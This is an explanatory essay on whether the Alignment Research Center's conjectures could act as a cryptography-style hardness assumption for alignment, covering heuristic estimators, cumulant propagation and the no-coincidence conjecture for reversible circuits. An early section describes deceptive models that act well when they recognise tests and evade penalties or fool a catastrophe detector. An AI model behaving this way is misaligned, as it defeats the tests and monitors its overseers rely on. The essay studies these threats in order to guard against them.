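# Conjectures about explaining neural networks as a hardness assumption for AI alignment

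## Why look for a hardness assumption in alignment, and what would one look like?

A hardness assumption is a precise but unproven statement that no efficient algorithm solves a given problem. Modern cryptography depends on such assumptions. For example, nobody has proved that factoring large numbers is hard, but a cryptographer can prove that anyone who breaks a certain cipher could also factor large numbers. The cipher's users then need to trust only the well-studied claim that factoring is hard.

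AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them, has no foundation of this kind. Developers train a model, test it and adjust it based on the results. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of a talk he gave in October 2025, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the field's recent progress as almost entirely empirical. He also describes the fear that methods backed only by empirical evidence may stop working on a system much more capable than its testers. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, a page of its research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute says that high-assurance alignment will require formal guarantees as well as observations.

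The closest candidates for a hardness assumption in alignment are conjectures about explaining neural networks, mostly from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley. To judge whether any of them could do for alignment what factoring does for encryption, we first need to understand the role factoring plays in encryption.

### How a cryptographic guarantee works

Until late in the twentieth century, cryptography was a craft. Katz and Lindell's textbook *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* describes a field in which some people invented ciphers and others broke them, without a settled notion of what made a code good. The shift cipher moves every letter along the alphabet by a secret number of places, and anyone can break it by trying all 26 keys. A cipher that uses a secret table to swap each letter for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but it can still be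 broken because the substitute for a common letter is equally common in the coded text.

Cryptographers replaced this cycle of invention and breakage with three principles, which Katz and Lindell set out: an exact definition of security, a precisely stated assumption that is as small as possible, and a rigorous proof that connects the two. The proof, called a security reduction, shows how to turn any successful attack on the system into an algorithm that violates the assumption.

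A cipher that Michael Rabin devised in 1979 has all three parts and can be described in a few lines. The recipient picks two large primes p and q, keeps them secret and publishes their product N. To encrypt a number m, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by N, which gives c = m² mod N (Cook 2019, *Encryption as secure as factoring*).

- **Definition of security.** Given N and c for a random m, no efficient algorithm finds a square root of c modulo N with more than a negligible chance of success.
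- **Hardness assumption.** No efficient algorithm factors N with more than a negligible chance, when N comes from the procedure that generates the keys.

Katz proves the reduction in full in the lecture notes *Introduction to Cryptography*. Suppose someone has an efficient program A that finds square roots modulo N. To factor N, pick a random y, compute z = y² mod N and run A on z. The result is some x with x² = y² mod N, so N divides (x − y)(x + y). Since z has four square roots and A receives no information about which one is y, half the time x is neither y nor −y. In that case N divides the product without dividing either bracket, and the greatest common divisor of x + y and N, which a computer finds quickly, is one of the two secret primes.

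For example, if N = 77 and y = 10, then z = 100 mod 77 = 23. If A returns 45, then 45 + 10 = 55, and the greatest common divisor of 55 and 77 is 11. In general, if A succeeds with probability ε, the factoring program succeeds with probability at least ε/2 and needs almost no extra computation. The better-known RSA cipher has no such proof. Cook notes that factoring is enough to break RSA, but that there might be an easier way.

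The factoring assumption mentions no messages, keys or eavesdroppers, so people can study it and try to refute it without caring about Rabin's cipher. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, make this independence their governing principle, arguing that a security proof is only as good as the assumption it rests on.

The security guarantee also applies only to the attackers covered by the definition, which leaves out those who can get the recipient to decrypt numbers of their choice. Such an attacker can square a random y, ask for the decryption, and use the answer to factor N about half the time. This breaks the cipher using the same steps as the security proof.

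### Certificates, NP and coNP

An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input ("polynomial time"). Trying every setting of n switches is not efficient, because there are 2ⁿ settings, or about 10³⁰ for 100 switches.

Many problems seem hard to solve although their answers are easy to check. One example is deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of true or false to its n variables makes it true. Finding such an assignment may take a very long search, but checking one is quick. The assignment serves as a certificate, a short string that lets an efficient algorithm confirm an answer, and Nordstrom (2015) notes that satisfiable formulas always have very short certificates. NP is the class of yes/no problems whose "yes" answers have certificates, and coNP is the class whose "no" answers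 have them.

The reverse problem, deciding whether a formula is *un*satisfiable, belongs to coNP because a satisfying assignment easily certifies a "no". A list of every assignment and how it fails would certify a "yes", but *Relationships among Classes*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the list is far too long. If NP and coNP were the same class, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. Most theorists expect the classes to differ, because evidence that a puzzle has no solution seems different in kind from evidence that it has one.

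Nobody has proved NP ≠ coNP, but Goldreich's *On Cryptographic Assumptions* lists it beside P ≠ NP among the standard assumptions of complexity theory, where P is the class of problems that efficient algorithms can solve. William Gasarch has polled researchers on P ≠ NP three times. *Guess Which Way* (2024) reports that 61% believed it in 2002 and 83% in 2012, and that 99% of experts did in 2019. These polls were about the weaker claim, since NP ≠ coNP implies P ≠ NP and nobody knows whether the reverse holds.

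The question "Is there an input on which this network does something catastrophic?" has an obvious certificate for "yes", namely the input, but finding one can be hard. Aaronson notes that deciding whether any input makes a network output 1 is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. A safety engineer would like to certify that *no* catastrophic input exists, and theorists do not expect a short proof of this to exist for every safe network. Most theorists would therefore already reject an alignment assumption that said otherwise, so a credible assumption has to be about something weaker than proof.

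### Why good behaviour in tests is not enough

A deceptive model behaves well in training and testing because it is pursuing another aim, and it would behave badly in other conditions. Its aim might be wide deployment, freedom from correction, or a high score.

An honest model and a deceptive one can give the same answers on every test input. Aaronson observes that any model a reputable company releases will already have said in testing that it wants to be helpful and harmless. Those answers don't show whether it will keep acting that way after deployment or gave them only because it recognised a test. More tests help only if some of them reproduce the conditions under which the two models behave differently, and a deceptive model that can recognise tests may act honestly whenever it recognises one.

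Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, argues in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that training could make misalignment worse. If a capable system drifted towards an ambitious long-term goal, it would have reason to look aligned in every evaluation, and its good scores would then reinforce the drift. He adds that penalising bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty.

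He writes that even people optimistic about monitoring typically expect it to break down once humans cannot recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out, and nobody knows when that will happen. He puts the chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before broadly superhuman AI at 20–30%. This estimate is a guess from someone who runs an organisation working on an alternative, but the argument about tests does not depend on it.

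### What an alignment counterpart would need

Each part of Rabin's guarantee should have a counterpart in alignment, and the definition of safety is the hardest to supply. Aaronson asks how anyone would state mathematically that an AI "will be nice", and suggests that this may be most of the problem. ARC's *Competing with sampling* avoids the question by supposing a second program, a catastrophe detector, that labels each output of the model as catastrophic or not. Safety is then measured by the probability of a catastrophic label over some distribution of inputs. ARC concedes that any detector built this way would be imperfect, and that a model smarter than the detector might fool it. As with Rabin's cipher, a proof would not rule out failures that the definition omits.

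The assumption would have to be precise and cover a whole class of computations. Assuming "this model is honest" is useless, because that is what is in doubt. People who have never seen the model can study a general statement about circuits or networks, much as number theorists can study factoring without seeing anyone's keys.

The last part is the reduction. The training process takes the role of the attacker, since it might produce deceptive models that pass every inspection. A reduction would show that any process able to do this at larger and larger scales violates the assumption. If the assumption were true, training might still produce deceptive models, but inspection would catch them.

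### ARC and its three proposals

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he has joined. He founded ARC in 2021. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visiting researcher's account, mentions ARC's reputation for being unusually theoretical. Christiano later worked at the US government's AI testing bodies, then returned to ARC as executive director in 2026.

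ARC wants explanations of why neural networks behave as they do. Christiano gives the example of testing GPT-5.6, a recent OpenAI model, on randomly generated mathematics problems. He can measure how often the model solves them, but he cannot predict that rate by analysing how the model works. ARC uses "explanation" to mean a string that would let an *algorithm* make such a prediction from the network's structure.

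*Competing with sampling* gives a simple example. Suppose the catastrophe detector raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold. Each condition has a one-in-a-million chance of holding, and the model's structure makes them independent. The chance of an alarm is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ random runs. An algorithm that receives the structural facts as input can estimate the three chances separately and multiply them, using about three million runs in all.

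A person can follow that explanation, but ARC does not expect this to be typical. An explanation might be as long as the network and just as opaque to a human reader. Most interpretability research, by contrast, looks for parts of a network that people can understand, and accepts that this will explain only some of the network. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* explains that ARC takes a different approach because nobody can safely assume that humans will be able to understand the structures that matter for safety. As a result, no one can check such an explanation by reading it and seeing whether it makes sense. ARC has to rely on the algorithm that uses the explanation, so it needs exact claims about what such algorithms can do.

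It has made three proposals.

- **Heuristic arguments** are formal but revisable arguments that support an estimate without proving it, and that treat quantities as independent until someone points out a correlation.
- **The computational no-coincidence conjecture** is that a single efficient verifier accepts every circuit with a certain wildly improbable property, given a suitable explanation, yet rejects 99% of random circuits whatever the explanation; ARC describes it as a much weaker version of NP = coNP.
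- **The matching sampling principle** is that an estimator working from a network's structure, with the help of a short explanation, can be as accurate as random sampling at the same computing cost.

Christiano separates ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding these explanations for neural networks is tractable, which he gives less than even odds. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one staff member's view of the programme, describes how ARC hopes developers would use the explanations. They would record structure as training creates it, use the record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate.

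The factoring assumption is that something cannot be done, whereas ARC conjectures that something can be done, because a verifier, an explanation or an estimator exists. A clever new algorithm that threatens a cipher might therefore be what ARC is looking for. The greater threat to ARC's conjectures is a result showing that some structure stays hidden from every efficient observer, which is the kind of result cryptographers try to prove.

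A reduction could still work. Breaking Rabin's cipher yields a factoring algorithm, which the assumption that factoring is hard rules out. A similar reduction for alignment would have to show that undetected deception yields a circuit or network whose surprising behaviour has no adequate explanation, which ARC's conjectures rule out. In one variant of the matching sampling principle, a second algorithm builds the explanation during training, using a comparable amount of compute. This variant can be stated in a form close to a cryptographic assumption, namely that no training process produces networks that every such algorithm fails to explain.

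## What is a heuristic argument, and what does it mean to presume independence?

A heuristic argument estimates a quantity by reasoning from its definition, without proving that the estimate is right. Mathematicians often use such arguments, but nobody has written exact rules for them as logicians have for proofs. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether an algorithm could reason this way. They hoped eventually to apply such an algorithm to neural networks, where they expected proofs to be out of reach.

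### The default guess

The presumption of independence is to estimate E[XY], the average value of XY, as E[X]E[Y] when we have estimates of E[X] and E[Y] but know nothing about how X and Y are related. The exact formula is E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X, Y), where the covariance Cov(X, Y) measures how much X and Y tend to rise and fall together. Without information about their relationship, we have no more reason to guess a positive covariance than a negative one, so the default guess is zero. Anyone who finds a correlation should revise the estimate.

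A circuit with three input bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, computes (x1 AND x2) AND (x2 AND x3). An AND gate multiplies its two inputs, so the probability that it outputs 1 is the average of their product. Each half of the circuit outputs 1 with probability 1/4, so treating the halves as independent gives 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 for the whole circuit. But once we notice that both halves contain x2, we can see that the circuit outputs 1 exactly when all three bits are 1, which has probability 1/8. The first estimate left out the covariance between the halves, which is 1/16.

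A missed correlation can also make an estimate too high. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, two gates with a shared input feed a final gate that outputs 1 when they disagree. Presuming independence gives a 30/64 probability that the final gate outputs 1, but the true probability is 16/64 because the shared input makes the two gates agree more often.

The main example from number theory is the twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. About one in ln N of the whole numbers up to N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, which supports the conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes.

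The estimate then needs corrections. Any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes lower that chance. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%.

The same reasoning applied to x and x + 1 predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many prime pairs. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only pair. The probability of 1 accounted for random variation in where the primes fall, but not for the possibility of an overlooked correlation.

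The default reasoning also fails for the equation a³ + b³ = c³. It implies that a solution in positive whole numbers almost surely exists, but there is none. An identity turns any solution into a larger one, and further analysis shows that every large solution must come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, the probability drops from 1 to 0. Christiano and colleagues consider such a complete reversal unusual. From a sample of Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory, they estimate that they could find a heuristic argument that convinced them for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warn against taking this figure too seriously, because they had no formal standard to stop them from being lenient, and a convincing argument can still be wrong.

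### Proof, sampling and heuristic argument

A proof rules out every correlation or coincidence that could make a claim false. This makes it much harder to find than a heuristic estimate, but it also means nobody needs to revise it later.

If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, it very probably outputs 1 on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues accept that this evidence from sampling is much more convincing than a heuristic estimate, because the sampler has no considerations to miss. The only risk is an unlucky sample, and more samples reduce that risk.

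They see two drawbacks in sampling. Estimating the probability of a rare event takes too many runs, as with the catastrophe detector described earlier, and the result does not show *why* the circuit behaves as it does. If someone scrambled the circuit's code beyond recognition but kept its function the same, the sampled estimate would not change.

A heuristic argument works forwards from the circuit's structure to its output, which can avoid both drawbacks. But if it leaves out an important correlation, repeating the calculation will not reveal the mistake. So the reliability of a low heuristic estimate of the risk of catastrophe would depend on which correlations the argument included.

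Christiano and colleagues describe heuristic argument as "deductive" reasoning from structure and sampling as "inductive" reasoning from observed outputs, but they admit that they cannot define the distinction formally. ARC's later term "mechanistic" has no formal definition either. The distinction does not depend on randomness, because a fixed pseudorandom rule could choose the sample inputs and the result would explain no more than random sampling does.

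They also accept that some proofs explain very little. Checking all 2ⁿ inputs of a circuit proves that it always outputs 1, but each check seems to succeed by coincidence. They tentatively suggest that a good explanation should be short and make the result unsurprising.

### What a heuristic estimator should do

A proof verifier is a program that checks whether a supposed proof of a statement is valid. A heuristic estimator would be the counterpart for heuristic arguments. It would take a mathematical expression Y and an argument π, or a set of arguments, and return an estimate of Y, written G(Y | π). Without a valid proof, a verifier can't establish whether the statement is true, whereas an estimator would always return its best estimate. Neither program has to find the proofs or arguments itself.

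*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no other information, each digit should count as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. An argument showing that the first digit is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and a second argument showing that the next digit is 4 should bring it back to 90. Given all twenty digits, the estimator G should return the true sum, 78.

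The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

- **Constants.** The estimate of a fixed number is that number.
- **Linearity.** The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
- **Respect for proofs.** A proof that X is at least 0 can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever other arguments G receives.
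- **Irrelevant arguments.** An argument that has nothing to do with X leaves the estimate of X unchanged.
- **Repetition and order.** Repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing.
- **Presumption of independence.** If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

Linearity rules out one natural estimator, which always returns the midpoint between the best lower and upper bounds that anyone has proved. Let A and B be two bits about which nobody can prove anything. The midpoint estimate for AB is 1/2, and so are the estimates for A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). These four products always add up to 1, so linearity requires their estimates to add up to 1 as well, but they add up to 2.

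Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties, and even one that had them might not be reasonable. Their main open problem is therefore to find an estimator that accepts as many intuitively valid arguments as possible without accepting spurious ones. They have no definition of "spurious", so they use cases where a large revision would astonish experts.

One such case is SHA-256, a widely used cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Presuming independence at each step of its calculation gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ that a random input produces all zeros. An argument that moved this estimate by as much as 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in code-breaking. For a case like this, with accepted estimate μ, they want a formal argument π that keeps G close to μ whatever other arguments anyone adds. They propose testing G on examples its designers have not seen, to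 stop people from writing the answers into it.

This research goal is much less exact than the factoring assumption. Two of the six properties are informal, and judging success depends on which arguments experts find convincing. The failure of one candidate for G would not show that no good estimator exists, so the goal is not yet a claim that anyone could refute.

### How true arguments can mislead

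The list deliberately does not require that more arguments improve an estimate, because they do not always do so, even when every argument is correct. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum starts at 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

In that example the estimate gets worse through bad luck, but someone who selects the arguments can make it worse deliberately. Suppose a sum has 100 terms, half of them +1 and half −1. A person who reveals only the positive terms moves the estimate from the correct value of 0 to 50 without stating anything false.

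Christiano and colleagues considered letting two opponents take turns, one arguing for a high estimate and the other for a low one. This fails on some infinite sums. Suppose each term is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, multiplied by a weight that slowly shrinks. The terms average zero, but one side can reveal 2s while the other can reveal only −1s, so the side arguing for a high estimate moves it further with each argument. The estimate then grows without limit even though the true sum is finite. Proving upper and lower bounds on the quantity does not guarantee that the estimate converges either.

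They think the problem affects only badly behaved quantities. If it affected all quantities, they write, their goal would be impossible and the project would be in doubt. The problem matters for alignment because somebody has to search for the explanation of a network, and a developer who searched for explanations that lowered the estimated risk of a catastrophe would be selecting arguments in this way. The 2024 paper still lists selected arguments as an obstacle, and suggests penalising an argument for every computation in it, so that short explanations score better than long lists of convenient facts.

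### Mean, covariance and cumulant propagation

The best concrete estimator in the 2022 paper works on circuits that only add and multiply. The inputs z1, z2 and so on are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The method estimates a circuit's average output by working through its gates in order.

The simplest version, mean propagation, keeps one number for each gate. For a circuit that computes (z1 + z2) × (1 + z2), it works as follows:

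1. Each input has mean 0, and the constant 1 has mean 1.
2. At an addition gate, add the means. So z1 + z2 has mean 0, and 1 + z2 has mean 1.
3. At a multiplication gate, presume independence and multiply the means. The output has an estimated mean of 0 × 1 = 0.

This estimate is wrong because the two factors share z2. Covariance propagation also tracks how each pair of gates varies together. The covariance of z2 with itself is 1. Adding a constant to one copy and the independent input z1 to the other does not change this, so 1 + z2 and z1 + z2 also have covariance 1. The estimate at the multiplication gate is then the product of the means plus the covariance, 0 + 1 = 1. Multiplying out (1 + z2)(z1 + z2) confirms this, because z2² averages 1 and the other terms average 0.

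Covariances only describe pairs of quantities, so covariance propagation can miss a relationship among three. Suppose a circuit computes u = z1 × z2, multiplies u by z1, and multiplies the result by z2. No two of u, z1 and z2 are correlated, so covariance propagation gives an average output of 0. But the output equals z1² × z2², which is never negative and has an average of 1.

Cumulants measure these higher-order relationships. The cumulant of one variable is its mean, and the cumulant of two is their covariance. For three variables, it is what remains of the average product after subtracting everything that the means and covariances explain:

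κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

For u, z1 and z2 this equals 1, and including it corrects the estimate to 1. Cumulant propagation tracks such quantities up to a chosen order and sets the rest to zero. This extends the presumption of independence from pairs of variables to larger groups.

Tracking every pair in a circuit with n gates takes about n² steps, and tracking higher-order cumulants takes more. In this system, an argument reduces the number of steps by listing the cumulants worth tracking, and the algorithm treats the rest as zero. Christiano and colleagues write that tracking higher cumulants keeps improving the estimates in practice, but they report no experiments. ARC later used cumulants on random neural networks.

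The method satisfies all their desired properties except respect for proofs. For example, let X, Y and Z have mean 0 and variance 1, with Cov(X, Y) = Cov(Y, Z) = 0.9, and suppose Cov(X, Z) is not on the list, so the method treats it as 0. It then estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 + 0 = −1.2, even though a square can't be negative.

In this case, a better guess for the missing covariance is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which makes the estimate positive. When the missing quantities are of higher order, Christiano and colleagues don't know of a fix that avoids an exponential slowdown. Replacing negative answers with 0 would throw away information, and a simple version of that rule would break linearity. For circuits of logic gates, the same method can estimate a probability as below 0 or above 1.

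### Should an estimator be able to predict its own errors?

In the 2024 paper, Christiano and colleagues try to narrow down what G should be by proposing a further property, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. Similarly, people who update their beliefs by the rules of probability cannot expect to revise an estimate upwards tomorrow, because they would already have raised it today.

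They first tried to write this as a condition on G's estimates of its own output. If Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then *iterated estimation* requires

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

In the square root example, an estimator that has only the first digit gives 90.5. It should also give 90.5 when it estimates what its answer will be once it has the second digit. A related condition, *error orthogonality*, requires that an estimate of another quantity X, based on the same arguments or fewer, not help G predict its error on Y.

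A programmer could satisfy either condition by adding a special rule to G that returns the required answer for expressions containing G, without making G any better at estimating. The conditions are also hard to use in a search for G, because they don't directly constrain what G returns for a simple expression that does not contain G.

The authors therefore tried an external test, which they call *accuracy*. Choose a probability distribution D over expressions and a quantity X that is easy to compute. Over D, the error should average zero when multiplied by X:

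E[(Y − G(Y | Π)) × X] = 0

Setting X = 1 requires only that the errors average zero, and other choices of X require more. For example, suppose Y = 2c1 + 3c2, where c1 and c2 are independent with mean 0. The estimator 3c2 has an error of 2c1, which averages zero, but anyone who knows c1 can predict it.

They tested accuracy on two problems. The first was to estimate the average product of many correlated normal variables. The exact answer is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs. There are too many of these to list, so each argument adds up only some of the terms. The natural way to combine two such partial sums is linear regression, which requires counting the terms they share. They proved that computing the averages needed for this regression is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula. They conjectured that no other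 efficient method can combine the sums accurately either. They found a method that estimates the overlap by sampling, but it can take exponentially long when the partial sums are nearly identical.

The second problem was estimating the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. Three presumptions of independence lead to three simple estimates, based on the row totals, the column totals and the total of the whole matrix. Regression combines these accurately, but it can give a negative answer for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent cannot be negative. One example is a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s. Another natural combination multiplies the row and column estimates and divides by the whole-matrix estimate. It avoids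 negative answers for matrices with no negative entries, but it fails the accuracy test.

Accuracy also depends on the choice of D, which seems arbitrary. ARC rejected accuracy as a way to formalise the principle and left open what should replace it. Neyman's 2024 dissertation, which Christiano and colleagues discuss, gives an estimator for logic circuits that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs, but uninformative arguments can change its estimates.

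In October 2024, two years after the first paper, ARC still described finding a reasonable G as an important and difficult open problem, but had become interested in a different approach that models the statistical distribution of a network's internal values layer by layer. ARC's two later proposals, the computational no-coincidence conjecture and the matching sampling principle, each require less than a general estimator.

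## What exactly does the computational no-coincidence conjecture say?

ARC's computational no-coincidence conjecture concerns only one property of one kind of circuit. It is an attempt to formalize an older idea about coincidences in mathematics.

### Coincidences and reasons

Mathematicians widely believe that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in it as often as it would in a random sequence. Each digit should appear a tenth of the time, each pair a hundredth of the time, and so on. Nobody has proved this, or even ruled out that every digit of π is 0 or 1 from some point on.

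Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, argues for believing it anyway. Any bias in the digits would need a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would make the bias obvious within the first million digits. People have now computed 62.8 trillion digits without finding a pattern.

His argument relies on what he calls the no-coincidence principle, which is that any mathematical coincidence that looks outrageous has a reason behind it. For example, the number e^(π√163) lies within a million-millionth of a whole number. The reason, which comes from number theory, is that the number is the sum of a series whose first two terms are the whole numbers 640,320³ and 744, and whose later terms are all tiny.

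A reason in this sense does not have to be a proof. The Alignment Research Center's example is Chebyshev's bias. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but their only proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which have not been proved.

Some unlikely things happen by luck. Six 9s in a row appear within the first thousand digits of π, which Gowers finds surprising, but not enough to need an explanation. He counts an event as a miracle only if it is very unlikely and very simple to describe, because there are so many complicated descriptions that some are bound to fit by chance. An exact version of the principle therefore has to compare how unlikely an event is with how many opportunities it had to happen.

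### The statement

ARC found that researchers disagreed about Gowers's intuition and that it was hard to debate without a formal statement. In 2023, ARC researchers formulated a formal version for reversible circuits, which ARC published in February 2025.

Every gate in a reversible circuit maps its inputs to its outputs one to one, so the whole circuit permutes the set of possible inputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits. C has property P if no input ending in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros.

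The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, that reads a circuit C and a string π, the explanation, and meets two conditions:

- For every reversible circuit C with property P, there is an explanation π that makes V accept, and the length of π is at most polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such π exists.

The same V has to work for every n and every circuit, but each circuit can have its own explanation, and the conjecture doesn't require an efficient way to find it. The first condition allows no exceptions, even for circuits designed to defeat V, while the second concerns only typical circuits.

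ARC suggests defining a random circuit as one with n² layers, where each layer randomly divides the 3n wires into n groups of three and applies a gate to each group. Each gate is equally likely to be any of the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one maps on three bits. ARC doubts that the exact distribution matters much, as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their bits well.

A circuit that flips every bit has property P, because any input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones. A less obvious example is a circuit in which each gate on the last wire either always flips that wire's bit or never does, and an odd number of them flip it. A 0 on that wire always comes out as 1, so no input ending in zeros gives an output ending in zeros.

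A simple verifier could handle all circuits of this second kind. The explanation would name one of the last n wires, and V would check each gate on that wire. Only one gate in 35 treats a given wire this way, so for n = 10 the chance that a random circuit has such a wire is below 10⁻¹⁵³. This verifier easily meets the second condition, but it fails the first because a circuit can have property P for many other reasons. ARC conjectures that one verifier can recognise all of these reasons.

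### How unlikely is property P?

Suppose C were a truly random permutation of the 3n-bit strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros, since the other 2n bits can be anything. Each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of giving an output that ends in n zeros, so we should expect 2²ⁿ × 2⁻ⁿ = 2ⁿ hits. These chances are almost independent, so the probability of no hits is about

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ)

For n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires and 1,048,576 inputs that end in ten zeros. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we expect 1,024 such inputs. The probability that there are none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

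e^(−2ⁿ) estimates only how often a circuit with no relevant structure would have property P by chance. As ARC points out, the true share of circuits with property P is much larger, because some circuits have it by construction. For n = 10, the circuits that always flip their last bit alone make up more than 10⁻¹⁵⁵ of the total.

Whether luck could produce any examples depends on how this probability compares with the number of possible circuits. In each layer, ARC's distribution allows (3n)!/(6ⁿ × n!) ways to sort the wires into groups and (8!)ⁿ ways to choose the gates. Multiplying these and raising the product to the power n² gives the number of possible circuits. ARC does not publish this comparison, so we calculated the figures below from its description.

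| n | Possible circuits | Probability of P by luck | Expected number of lucky circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁶⁴¹⁴ | 10⁻⁴⁴⁵ | 10⁵⁹⁶⁹ |
| 15 | 10²²⁸⁰⁹ | 10⁻¹⁴²³¹ | 10⁸⁵⁷⁸ |
| 16 | 10²⁷⁹⁰⁷ | 10⁻²⁸⁴⁶² | 10⁻⁵⁵⁵ |
| 20 | 10⁵⁶⁰³³ | 10⁻⁴⁵⁵³⁹¹ | 10⁻³⁹⁹³⁵⁸ |

For n up to 15, we should expect enormous numbers of circuits to have property P by chance. From n = 16 onwards, we should expect no circuits to have it by chance, so by Gowers's principle any circuit that has P should have it for a reason.

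The lucky circuits at small n are consistent with the conjecture because V can check them without an explanation. For n = 15, V can run the circuit on all 2³⁰ relevant inputs, about a billion. Much deeper circuits are more numerous, so some could be lucky at larger n. But these circuits would need close to 2ⁿ gates, and V's time limit grows with the size of the circuit, so V would again have time to try every relevant input.

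This is still an argument about what to expect, so it does not rule out an unlikely exception. ARC therefore suspects that, if the conjecture is true, no one can prove or disprove it from the standard axioms of mathematics.

### Do random circuits behave like random permutations?

The estimate e^(−2ⁿ) treats a random circuit as a random permutation. To support this, ARC cites an unproven conjecture that random reversible circuits with roughly n layers are *pseudorandom*, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from truly random permutations.

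Gay, He and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits* that these circuits have a weaker property called approximate k-wise independence. For any k different inputs fixed in advance, the k outputs of a random circuit have almost the same joint distribution as k different random strings. They show that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about n × k² layers are enough for circuits on n bits whose gates act on neighbouring wires in a line.

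ARC's circuits instead connect wires at random. For random wiring, Gay and colleagues cite an older theorem by Brodsky and Hoory that requires on the order of n³k² gates. ARC's circuits have n³ gates, which is comparable when k is small, but Brodsky and Hoory draw their gates from a narrower set.

Even k = 2 is enough to show that property P is rare. If the outputs are pairwise independent, the number of hits has a mean of about 2ⁿ and a variance no larger than about 2ⁿ. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity falls far from its mean, then bounds the probability of no hits by about 2⁻ⁿ, or about one in a thousand for n = 10. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, restate ARC's conjecture before proposing a version for neural networks. They also rely on Gay and colleagues for the claim that P is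 rare.

A bound of 2⁻ⁿ is small enough for the 99% condition but much larger than e^(−2ⁿ), so the claim that luck produces no examples at large n remains an assumption. A proof of pseudorandomness would not settle it either. Finding a hit by sampling takes about 2ⁿ tries, so an efficient algorithm's failure to find one would be almost no evidence that none exists.

There is some indirect evidence that the circuits behave as ARC assumes. When a permutation built from many small random gates is approximately 4-wise independent, Gay and colleagues know of no efficient algorithm that can distinguish it from a random permutation.

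### Versions that ARC gave up

ARC first tried the idea on graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. One type of random graph has three groups of n points and joins each pair of points from different groups with a probability proportional to 1/√n. If n = 10,000 and the probability is 1/100, the graph has a million triangles on average, give or take a few thousand.

ARC called it an outrageous coincidence for a graph to have slightly more than n^1.75 triangles (ten million in this example). If the number of triangles followed a normal distribution, then for large enough n we would not expect even one such graph among all possible graphs.

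The no-coincidence statement for triangles turned out to be true. A verifier given a short explanation can recognise every large graph that has too many triangles, while the share of random graphs it accepts shrinks towards zero. ARC restricted this verifier to linear time, since a slower one could simply count the triangles.

Similar results hold for polygons with more sides and for the permanent of a matrix, even though computing a permanent is #P-hard. ARC concluded that these settings were too simple to test the principle properly and turned to circuits, which can express many more mathematical questions.

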